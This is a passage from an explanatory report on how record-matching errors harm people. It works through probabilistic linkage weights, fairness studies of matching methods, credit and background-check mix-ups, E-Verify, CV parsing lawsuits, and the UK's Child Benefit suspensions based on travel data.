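Ana's match score of 0.96 could have come about like this. If two districts hold 100,000 records each, pairing every record in one with every record in the other gives 10 billion pairs. If 5,000 people appear in both districts, one pair in two million is a true match. These figures and the other probabilities in the table are invented.

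| Evidence | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | | | −20.9 |
| Same surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 |
| Same birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 |
| Similar first name | 0.05 | 0.002 | +4.6 |
| Different address | 0.20 | about 1 | −2.3 |
| Total | | | +4.5 |

A total of 4.5 gives a 96% probability of a match. The names alone would give about 1%, which is why name-only matching in consumer reports is risky.

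The birth date contributes most to the score, but Anna's is only a clerk's placeholder. The Australian Bureau of Statistics gives missing values their own weight, based on how often the field is missing among matches and among non-matches. If the clerk had left the date blank, and blanks were equally common in both groups, the field would not have changed the score, and the probability of a match would have been about 0.2% instead of 96%. But with a blank date, the software would probably also have missed the match if Anna really had been Ana.

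Another solution is to give common values less weight. Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, extended earlier techniques for this at the US Census Bureau. The Ministry of Justice's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* explains how Splink does it. If 1 January 1990 appeared in one record in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 assumed for a typical date, agreement on it would add only 9.9. Ana's score would fall to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.95. But developers have to turn this adjustment on for each comparison.

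Adding the weights together assumes that the fields are independent. The ministry gives the example of "Mohammed Khan", a fairly common full name although neither part is especially frequent. Separate weights for the first name and surname would exaggerate the evidence for a match, so the ministry suggests adjusting for the frequency of the full name. Adding the weights also exaggerates the evidence that twins are the same person. They share a birth date, usually a surname and often an address because they are twins, but the model treats these as three separate coincidences.

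### Names that differ between records

A model that uses the same m for everyone will be wrong for people whose details change more often than average. With m = 0.95 for surnames, a different surname lowers the total by 4.3. If 30% of true matches among married women involved a change of surname, the correct penalty for them would be only 1.7, and the model would underestimate the odds of a match by a factor of six. If blocking requires the same surname, the software will not compare a woman's records from before and after the change.

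Transliteration can cause the same problem for someone who has never changed their name. One clerk may write a Russian first name as "Elena" and another as "Yelena". Many tools score how similar two spellings are. Jaro-Winkler, a popular measure, gives extra credit when two names start with the same letters, which these two don't. In *How ethnic name variations influence data linkage results*, Lam (2024) examined name changes in US voter records using Jaro-Winkler thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Lam concludes that the measure can produce different distributions of scores for different ethnic groups. A threshold that works well for one group's names may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another's.

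Name order is easier to deal with. A clerk who is unfamiliar with Chinese names may swap the family name and first name, so that neither field matches a correct record. Splink can check whether the two names are swapped, and some other methods sort the words in a name alphabetically before comparing them. But every such allowance also creates another way for records of different people to match. For example, software that ignores name order cannot distinguish James Thomas from Thomas James by name.

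### Which groups had more errors

*Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 matching methods on eight datasets. One method used hand-written rules, seven used classical machine learning and five used neural networks. Six of the datasets were standard test sets, mostly of songs, products and publications. The researchers built the other two from public data about people, because privacy rules make real personal records hard to obtain.

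One of these imitated a no-fly list. The researchers took names from a US dataset of criminal records and made a passenger list that was 80% white and 20% Black, and a no-fly list that was 48% white and 52% Black. They added random typing errors, then matched the lists on first name, surname and race. The classical methods that could handle the data made no mistakes, but all five neural networks made some. One of them, Ditto, matched James Brown with "Samanthai Browne".

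The second dataset listed computer scientists at universities in China and Germany, again with random typing errors. The software could compare only their names and countries. Names from China are often very similar once written in the Latin alphabet, and Ditto wrongly matched Qingming Huang with Qing-Hu Huang. The table shows the neural networks' results on both datasets, in per cent.

| Neural network | False links, Black passengers | False links, white passengers | True matches found, China | True matches found, Germany |
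|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepMatcher | 20 | 18 | 48 | 72 |
| Ditto | 31 | 22 | 59 | 85 |
| GNEM | 17 | 9 | 78 | 90 |
| HierMatcher | 22 | 16 | 47 | 78 |
| MCAN | 19 | 5 | 40 | 70 |

Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that groups can fare worse when a list contains a disproportionate number of their members and when their names resemble one another more. The no-fly figures are shares of the links, so they do not show how much more likely the software was to stop an innocent Black passenger. But the make-up of the list does affect that risk. If people's names mostly resemble names within their own group, a Black passenger has 2.6 times as many potential false matches on a list that is 52% Black as on one of the same length that is 20% Black.

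Neither test is a good guide to error rates in a real office, because an office would normally have birth dates as well. The results also depended heavily on the method. A random forest, which is a classical method, found 96% of the true matches for China and 89% for Germany, and at least 98% of its links were correct for both. Naive Bayes, another classical method, found 99% of the true matches in both countries, but only 3% of its links for China and 58% for Germany were correct. An office with short, structured records may be better off with a well-chosen older method than with a neural network.

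### Matches lost before any comparison

Blocking can lose a true match before the software scores it. Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani (2024), in *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching*, tested eight blocking methods on seven datasets and measured how many true matches survived in a "majority" and a "minority" group. In a dataset of products sold by Amazon and Google, one method kept 84.8% of the majority's matches but only 66.7% of the minority's. The gap was still about 18 percentage points when the researchers assumed that the software judged every remaining pair correctly, because it cannot link records it never compares.

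The minority in that example was Microsoft products, with just 60 true matches. The study's closest equivalent to a group of people was a set of publications with a woman's name among the authors, where the gaps were about one point or less and favoured the minority. The study therefore shows convincingly that blocking can treat groups differently, but it is weak evidence about which groups of people would lose out.

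Moslemi and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt simple fixes. In a dataset of songs, the blocking method that kept the most true matches kept 100% of them for the majority but 92.5% for the minority, so better results overall did not guarantee equal ones. Removing the field that defined the minority usually widened the gap, and they suggest this was because the field had helped the software recognise what was distinctive about the minority's records.

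Looser blocking would find more true matches but take longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* recommends at most about 20 million comparisons on an ordinary laptop, which is 0.4% of the pairs in a database of 100,000 records. It also warns that common values can generate a disproportionate number of comparisons. A developer might respond by comparing people with common surnames only if they also share a postcode, but this would miss matches for those who have moved. The Ministry of Justice's *Blocking Rule Performance* advises developers to start with strict rules and loosen them step by step, checking how the results change. An office that measures accuracy only on the pairs its software compared would not notice the matches it had missed.

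### Matching with language models

Language models may be better at judging difficult pairs. Allen and Hatfield, researchers at the US Federal Reserve, tested four larger models on names and addresses from US sanctions lists. The models produced 92% fewer false matches and found 11% more true ones than the best traditional method for measuring text similarity. They often correctly matched "Havin Bank Ltd" with Havin Bank Limited and rejected "Haven Banking Co."

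These results may not apply to people. The test covered only organisations and street addresses in ten mostly English-speaking or Western European countries, and another language model helped create the variations. Allen and Hatfield left out individuals because the lists contain many phonetic transliterations of their names. Such transliterations are one of the main difficulties in matching immigration records. Newer models may handle them well, but an office would have to test this.

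Language models are also slow. The larger ones took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair, so comparing 5 billion pairs one after another would take about 71 years. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using simple methods for the easy pairs and a language model for the rest. This cut the time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, but a large database would still need blocking.

In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained record-matching models of different sizes and designs 1,215 times on records of products, software, publications, books and films. The larger models did not consistently perform better, and they relied more on shortcuts, meaning patterns that work in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Models that wrote their answer as text were the most robust to data that differed from the training data. An agency that buys a model trained on another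 agency's records should therefore test it on its own records.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to finding duplicates in lists of sanctioned entities and politically exposed people. A traditional system first proposes a pair. One language model then decides whether it is a match, and another looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, a human reviews the pair. This should catch some errors, but not those that both models make.

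### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to compare more information. Suppose the districts also recorded place of birth, which agrees for 95% of true matches and 5% of pairs of different people. If Ana's and Anna's places of birth differed, their score would fall from 0.96 to 0.54. A reliable identity number would help even more, but some people, such as new arrivals, may not have one. Collecting more data is also more intrusive. The Ministry of Justice sometimes uses ethnicity, nationality, height and weight to find duplicate prison records, but a benefits office could hardly justify collecting details such as weight from its applicants.

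Shahbazi and colleagues recommend testing several methods and using the best one for each group. An office could also set a separate threshold for each group, but that would help less where the software both misses more true matches and makes a larger share of false links for one group. The neural networks did both for China compared with Germany, so changing the threshold would reduce one problem but worsen the other. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly affect fairness. In the song dataset, Ditto met the researchers' fairness standard for every genre at 0.60 but failed it for seven at 0.65.

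Both approaches require the office to know each person's group, and treating people differently by ethnicity may be unlawful. Adjusting for common names seems a better first step because it needs no data on ethnicity, but it does need name statistics that fit the applicants. A surname that is rare nationally may be common among the applicants at one asylum office, and national figures would then give too much weight to a match on that surname.

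An office can also send uncertain matches to a human. If one in a million of the 5 billion pairs were uncertain, staff would have 5,000 pairs to review. At five minutes each, that is about 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers who see only the same names and dates as the software may do little better than guess. In Ana's case, a phone call to the other district would have taken little effort and might have prevented a wrongful refusal. But reviewing uncertain pairs does not catch false matches that score 0.999 or recover true matches that blocking has already discarded.

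It is hard to tell how well these remedies work for different groups. The Ministry of Justice's *Bias in Data Linking, continued* (2024) reports that testing for bias with real data and human labels is possible to some degree but has major shortcomings. Developers can instead test with artificial records, for which they know which ones belong to the same person. *Synthetic Identifiers for Data Linkage Evaluations*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, reports that such tests were more realistic when errors were associated with people's other characteristics, as they are in real records. A test that adds typing errors at random, as Shahbazi and colleagues' test did, could therefore underestimate the problems of people whose names clerks often misspell.

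## Credit and hiring: errors in reports about applicants

Lenders and employers often rely on other companies to match records to applicants. A lender knows little about a new applicant, so it buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. An employer may buy a criminal-record check from a screening company. Neither buyer normally sees how closely the records matched the applicant, so a stranger's debt or conviction looks like the applicant's own.

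Most of the evidence comes from US databases that matched people by fixed rules rather than AI, so it is more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for estimating the error rates of newer tools.

### How a stranger's debt enters a credit file

US lenders and debt collectors regularly send credit bureaus lists of accounts with names, addresses, birth dates and often Social Security numbers. The bureau has to decide whose file each account belongs in. Its matching rules must tolerate some differences, because people move and clerks mistype numbers. This makes a father and son who share a name and an address hard to tell apart, and the son's unpaid credit card may end up in the father's file. The father then gets a bad credit score because of his son's debt, even though the scoring software works correctly.

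A stricter matching rule would keep out more of the son's debts but also leave out more of the father's own accounts. According to the CDIA (2004), the credit bureaus' trade association, Congress asked the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, in 2003 to study the effects of requiring bureaus to match more personal details.

In July 2017 the bureaus began accepting court judgments and tax liens only if the entry had a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a birth date. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in 2018 that this change removed all civil judgments and about half of the tax liens from credit reports. Many of those judgments must have been in the right person's file, so lenders lost accurate information along with the mistakes.

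### FTC's accuracy study

In 2013 the FTC published the first major study of credit report errors to involve consumers, lenders, the credit bureaus and the company behind the widely used FICO score. The 1,001 participants resembled the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped them look for errors in 2,968 reports, about three per person. Participants then disputed any suspected errors that could affect their credit standing. After the bureaus responded, the researchers compared the new reports and scores with the old ones.

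The table combines FTC's summary with figures from its report that appear in Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*.

| Result on at least one report | Share of participants |
|---|---:|
| Found a potentially material error | 26% |
| Bureau changed the report after a dispute | 21% |
| Credit score changed | 13% |
| Score changed by more than 25 points | about 5% |
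| Moved to a better credit risk tier | 5.2% |
| Score changed by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

The bureaus changed the credit reports of 206 of the 262 people who filed disputes, the FTC later told a Senate committee. The main confirmed errors were in entries on accounts and debt collection, according to Orrick's *FTC Releases Results of Credit Reporting Study* (2013). Only some of these errors would have come from false matches, since a lender can also report the wrong balance for the right person.

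CDIA's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (2013) presents the same results as good news. It points out that only 2.2% of reports had an error that would raise the price of credit, and that 88% of errors came from lenders and other data sources. The 2.2% counts reports (about 65) and the 5.2% in the table counts people (about 52), so the two figures are compatible. The 2.2% is the better guide when a lender buys one report, but the 5.2% matters more to someone whose lenders may use any of the three bureaus. An applicant pays the same higher interest rate whether the bureau or the data source made the mistake.

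The study probably missed some errors, because participants had little reason to dispute mistakes that made them look better and could not dispute the omission of a good account they had forgotten. It may also have counted some correct entries as errors, since a bureau may delete a correct entry when the lender does not answer a dispute in time. The study found that about one person in twenty had an error that could have made a car loan more expensive, but it did not follow loan applications, so it does not show whether lenders refused any of these people.

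Newer figures are less reliable because they come from volunteers, who are more likely to take part if they suspect a problem, and because the credit bureaus did not confirm the errors. Consumer Reports, a non-profit consumer organisation, asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their reports in 2021, and 34% found at least one error, though only 11% found one in their account information. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44% found an error and 27% found one they considered serious, but this increase does not show that reports got worse. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* attributes a peak in US consumer litigation in 2025 partly to credit-reporting disputes, but people may have become more willing to sue, so the number of lawsuits does not show that reports got worse either.

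A credit score can be wrong even when the report behind it is right. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for three weeks in 2022, and the company has agreed to pay $100 million to settle the resulting class action. Equifax said the error affected figures it calculated from the reports, such as the age of someone's oldest account, but not the reports themselves. Applicants who checked their reports would therefore have found nothing to correct. The company estimated that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. One plaintiff said a lender had refused her a car loan because of the error, but the settlement does not establish how many others were refused loans because of it.

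### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California. A credit check from the bureau TransUnion warned the dealer that his name partly matched two names on a US government list of security threats (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court Limits Plaintiff Class in TransUnion ‘Terrorist List’ Case*, 2021). The match was false, but the dealer told him he could not buy on credit because he was on a "terrorist list" (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021).

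TransUnion compared customers with the sanctions list by name alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Because almost nobody is on such a list, nearly all the alerts from this method are false. If a bureau screens 10 million people, including one sanctions target, and one in 10,000 of the others shares a name with someone listed, the software flags about 1,000 innocent people along with the target. Comparing birth dates as well would remove nearly all of these false alerts.

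Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021. TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to businesses for 1,853 members of the class, and the court held that only they had suffered a concrete harm and could sue in federal court. The other 6,332 people's alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files during the period in question, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

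The ruling draws a distinction similar to that between an error and its effect on a decision, but it sets a fairly low bar for harm. The court did not require each of the 1,853 people to show that they had lost a loan, because it treated sending a business a misleading alert about someone as harmful in itself. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought that the remaining people had been harmed too. His view has some merit, because an alert left in a file can reach a lender the next time the person applies for credit. California's appeal courts have since disagreed about whether people without a concrete injury can bring such claims in state court, according to Littler, an employment law firm.

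### Credit files that contain too little

A credit file can also disadvantage someone even if it contains no mistakes. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines how well US credit scores predict failure to repay for different groups. The scores were noisier for groups that lenders have historically underserved, including ethnic minorities and people on low incomes, meaning that people with the same score differed more in how likely they were to repay.

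This matters because a lender that learns little from someone's record has to rely more on the average. Suppose 10% of all applicants default, the lender accepts only those with an expected default rate below 5%, and an applicant's record on its own suggests a rate of 2%. If the lender gives the record a weight w, its estimate is

w × 2% + (1 − w) × 10%

With a long and informative record, w might be 0.8, which gives 3.6%, and the lender approves the loan. With a short record, w might be 0.5, which gives 6%, and the lender refuses. The two records look equally good, but the short one is weaker evidence. Noise also makes bad records look less bad, but that would rarely get anyone approved by a lender this strict.

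Blattner and Nelson found that most of the difference in noise came from the data in the credit reports, particularly files with little credit history, rather than from how well the scoring model fitted each group. A lender could fix a biased model, such as one trained mainly on white borrowers, by building a better one, but a better model cannot recover payments that nobody recorded.

They also estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates roughly in half. The figure comes from an economic model of the US mortgage market, so it is evidence that missing information leads to loan denials in general, but it does not identify anyone who was denied for that reason. The study also does not show how many files are thin because of preprocessing. A missed match can leave out half of someone's payment history, but many people with thin files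 have borrowed very little.

### Someone else's conviction

Screening companies collect criminal records from courts and police and match them to job applicants. Courts often leave Social Security numbers, and sometimes birth dates, out of public records to protect privacy, so the company may have little more than a name to match.

In *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), the criminologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared official New Jersey records for 101 people with two commercial background checks on each person. One check was subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit and background reports, and the other was not. The regulated check contained at least one false entry for 60% of participants, and the unregulated one did for 50%. Each check also missed at least one genuine entry for about 90% of participants, so nearly all of them had real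 criminal records and the rates do not apply to ordinary job applicants. The false entries also include mistakes about a person's own case, so the rates do not show how often the checks confused one person with another.

*Williams v. First Advantage*, which a US appeals court decided in 2020, shows how a mix-up can make someone lose work. The screening company First Advantage twice attributed the crimes of other men called Ricky Williams to Richard Williams, in reports to two different employers about a year apart. Williams got the first report corrected, but that did not prevent the second error, because the company matched his name against court records again for each employer. The company's policy was to look for a third identifier when an applicant had a common name, but its staff did not follow it. The court upheld $250,000 in compensation and reduced the punitive damages from $3.3 million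 to $1 million.

Mix-ups are more likely for people with common surnames. According to US census figures, 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population. The CFPB cited this figure in 2021 when it advised screening companies that matching by name alone was illegal. It withdrew that advice in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The FCRA still requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", so a company that matches by name alone risks losing in court.

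### E-Verify

Many US employers use E-Verify, a government system that compares a new employee's details with Social Security and immigration records to confirm that they may work. If the details don't match, the system issues a provisional mismatch, and the employee has a few days to start contesting it. The check comes after a job offer, so an error puts a job the person already has at risk. The system looks up records using fixed rules and doesn't need AI.

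The research company Westat evaluated E-Verify for the government in 2007 and found that error rates varied widely by citizenship. The system wrongly reported a mismatch for about 0.1% of US-born citizens, between 1% and 2% of authorised non-citizens and almost 10% of citizens born abroad. Naturalised citizens fared worst because the check relied on Social Security records, which often still listed them as foreigners even though they had told another agency about their new status. The government added naturalisation records to the system in 2008, which should have prevented many of these errors.

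The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the system again in *Employment Verification* (2010). Of about 8.2 million new employees checked in the 2009 financial year, 0.3% received a mismatch and then proved that they were authorised to work. Another 2.3%, or about 189,000 people, never resolved theirs. The government could not tell how many of them were authorised but had not contested the result, perhaps because their employer never told them about it. The 0.3% therefore counts only the errors that people corrected in time, and the number of authorised workers who lost their jobs is unknown.

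GAO also found that people whose names differed between documents were still at risk of errors, and that this was more likely to affect those born abroad. These figures are too old to describe the system today, but any tool that checks a person's current status against a database that another agency updates late will still produce such errors, however well it reads the records.

### A candidate who never appears

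CV-reading software, usually called a parser, extracts details such as job titles, dates and qualifications from each CV and puts them into a database. It can misread a detail or miss it. Missing a detail may be worse in hiring, because recruiters often search the database instead of reading every CV.

Suppose Ana Petrova applies for a job as a logistics planner. She has a "specialist diploma" from a Russian university, which takes five years and roughly corresponds to a master's degree. The parser's education field has the options "bachelor's", "master's" and "doctorate", so the parser does not recognise her diploma and leaves the field blank. When the recruiter searches for applicants with a degree, Ana is not among the results.

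The recruiter has 400 applicants, 150 of whom have degrees. The numbers are invented.

| Where they got their degree | Applicants | In the search results | Missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same country | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Abroad | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 150 | 132 | 18 |

All 132 people in the results do have a degree, so the list looks correct. Even a recruiter who reads every CV on it will find no sign of the 18 people who are missing. In the formula for lasting wrong outcomes, the share of these errors that nobody catches is therefore 100%, however careful the recruiter is. The Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act would nevertheless exempt a tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database.

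The recruiter could find the problem by reading a random sample of the 268 hidden CVs. If she read 40, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one applicant with a degree. She could also search the full text of the CVs for words such as "diploma", or treat a blank field as "unknown" and include those applicants in the results. Including them would take her some time, because many people with a blank field really have no degree.

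Ana may not lose much from one such search. If all 150 graduates had an equal chance of getting the job, she lost a 1 in 150 chance by being omitted. But if she applies for 60 similar jobs and every employer uses the same parser and the same search, she loses about a 33% chance of at least one offer. Different parsers with the same error rate would have hidden her from some employers but not others.

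There is little public evidence on how often this happens. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a CV parser used on a hiring platform at the Chinese company Alibaba and names the lack of standard datasets and evaluation tools as one of the main problems in CV parsing. Such tests measure whether the software fills in the fields correctly, not whether applicants lose interviews because a field was left blank.

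There is better evidence that recruiters' searches exclude suitable people. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), Joseph Fuller and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed executives in the US, the UK and Germany, 88% of whom agreed that their hiring systems rejected qualified, highly skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job description. About half of the companies filtered out people with a gap of more than six months in their employment. The survey recorded what employers believe about their own systems, not how many applicants were rejected, and it mostly concerns searches that worked as intended. But a parser that misses one job on a CV also creates a gap, and an employer with such a filter would reject the applicant for it.

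### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Two US lawsuits concern software that may have kept applicants from being considered. Neither court has decided whether the software harmed anyone unlawfully.

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, accuses the HR software company Workday of discriminating against applicants who are Black, female, over 40 or disabled. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the recently amended claims to continue, including one that the software can screen out people with disabilities because of "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. Lin also held that California law can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court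 Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge not to let the applicants sue as a group, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age discrimination claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's article *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). To belong to the group, people must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority.

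This argument may succeed, but an applicant has little way of knowing which features an employer had switched on. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at any employer. The useful comparison would be how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the software.

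In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants object to reports that the hiring software company Eightfold allegedly compiles for employers. They argue that the reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so applicants should have been told about them and given a chance to correct them. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that they do not claim the algorithm was biased. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes how the software extracts skills and job titles, compares them with the position, and scores the applicant from 0 to 5.

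The claims in the two cases concern different steps.

| Claim | Case | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Features that compare CVs with job postings disadvantage protected groups | Workday | Scoring, using extracted data |
| Employment gaps stand in for disability | Workday | Scoring, though the gaps come from extracted dates |
| The company gathers data about applicants from outside sources without telling them | Eightfold | Preprocessing |
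| Applicants cannot check or correct the data | Eightfold | Preprocessing and scoring |
| The company ranks applicants by "likelihood of success" without the safeguards FCRA requires | Eightfold | Scoring |

The Eightfold case is more relevant to preprocessing, but it is not evidence of a preprocessing error. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The complaint's account of those applications identifies no false entry in the data and does not show that PayPal rejected them because of the score. Kistler says she lost the chance to find out whether the data was wrong or the score led to the rejections.

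In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that FCRA does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a further filing in July, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Mills still described the question as open on 1 October (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026), and the court does not seem to have ruled on it by early December.

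The FCRA defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that does "assembling or evaluating" of information about people for others. Because of the "or", a company can fall under the law for putting a file together even if it never scores anyone. The CFPB applied this reasoning to hiring software in a 2024 circular, but the Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The court will have to interpret the 1970 law without that guidance. If it sides with Kistler, companies that assemble such files would have to let applicants see and dispute the data, which might have revealed Ana's missing diploma.

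## Benefits: when matched data stops a payment

A benefits agency can turn down a new applicant, as a lender or employer might after relying on a wrong report, but it can also stop payments that a family already relies on for food and rent. It may do so because of a match between two databases, before anyone has spoken to the family.

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. The official accounts mention no AI in the matching, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff rather than software decided to suspend each payment. Two older schemes, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, also followed simple programmed rules. Only Samagra Vedika, in the Indian state of Telangana, belongs to a family of matching tools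 that officials have presented as AI.

### From a flight to a suspended payment

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. Once HMRC has approved a claim, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving money for years. HMRC could not reliably find these parents until it began using travel data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

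HMRC sends the Home Office each claimant's name, birth date, address and National Insurance number. The Home Office searches its travel records for each claimant and returns the names of those who seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Airlines do not collect National Insurance numbers, so the match presumably depends mostly on names and birth dates.

The travel records consist mainly of passenger details that airlines submit before departure. They show who intended to fly, so someone who cancels at the last minute can still appear in them. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals was not available on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. At first the Home Office searched only flight records, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry seemed never to have come back.

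The Home Office warned HMRC that these records could not establish on their own where someone lived. HMRC treated them as a reason to ask questions, but it suspended the payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and only then wrote to the claimant for evidence. Anyone who did not reply within a month could lose the benefit altogether. HMRC suspended payments first because this protected public funds and prompted people to get in touch, according to an internal document described in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. As a result, every wrong flag that led to an enquiry stopped a family's payment, at least temporarily.

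The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes some of the people affected. One woman had booked a trip to a wedding in Norway that never took place. Another was in intensive care with sepsis on the day she supposedly emigrated. In both cases the Home Office had found the right person but didn't know that she hadn't left the country. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC thought she had moved. Her case looks more like a false match, though she suspects identity theft and nobody seems to have established the cause. She thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment didn't arrive.

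### What changed after the pilot

HMRC tried the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Before opening enquiries, experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped 527 cases that showed signs the person still worked in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It predicted that a full rollout would save about £14 for every £1 it cost.

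The rollout began in August 2025, but the experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. The payroll check takes some judgement because a workplace pension can appear in the records of someone who has moved abroad. HMRC considered the check too complicated for the new staff and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment.

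The Home Office also searched a longer period, the last five years instead of the last 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had started. As a result, HMRC questioned some claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence. HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, from 14 questions to 73, without testing it.

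The National Audit Office compared the results as they stood in April 2026.

| Result | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

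The change in when HMRC ran the payroll check cannot explain much of the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages count the people whom the check cleared, whether it came before or after the suspension. HMRC says the fall occurred because it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. It also says that the payroll check it eventually ran was less strict than the one in the pilot. Some people counted as eligible may therefore not have been entitled. The longer search period probably contributed too, since a parent who spent 2021 abroad may have been home for years, but the auditors did not estimate its effect.

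Suspending payments before asking recipients did more damage than the lack of an initial check. If HMRC had run the same check at the start, 5,327 eligible people would have kept their payments, but another 8,829 would still have lost theirs, making up 48% of the remaining suspensions. Even the pilot, which HMRC regarded as a success, stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people, or 39% of those it suspended.

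HMRC was slow to see the problem partly because it tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants fared, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase. However, the number of phone calls it handled about the scheme rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, much more steeply than the number of open enquiries.

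HMRC then acted fairly quickly. It stopped opening enquiries, apologised and ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments automatically, and by the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour. HMRC backdated the payments but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. A family with two children gets £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so two months without the benefit would leave it about £390 short. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

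### Why Northern Ireland fared worst

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, reports in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of them, or 90%, were eligible. The eligibility rate for the rest of the UK, calculated from his figures, was about 60%.

The difference arises because Dublin airport is convenient for many people in Northern Ireland, and travellers can cross the land border without leaving a record. If a family flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove home, the data showed their departure but not their return. These gaps were already documented when the rollout began.

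HMRC official Jonathan Athow told the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the pilot had covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is not very convincing. If 90% of those people had been eligible, that would have been about 126 people, compared with about 54 at the pilot's overall rate. A difference that large would have been obvious to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. The UK-wide average hid it because so few claimants live there.

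Northern Ireland had the highest rate of wrongful suspensions, but about 95% of the families affected lived elsewhere.

### Why the published counts differ

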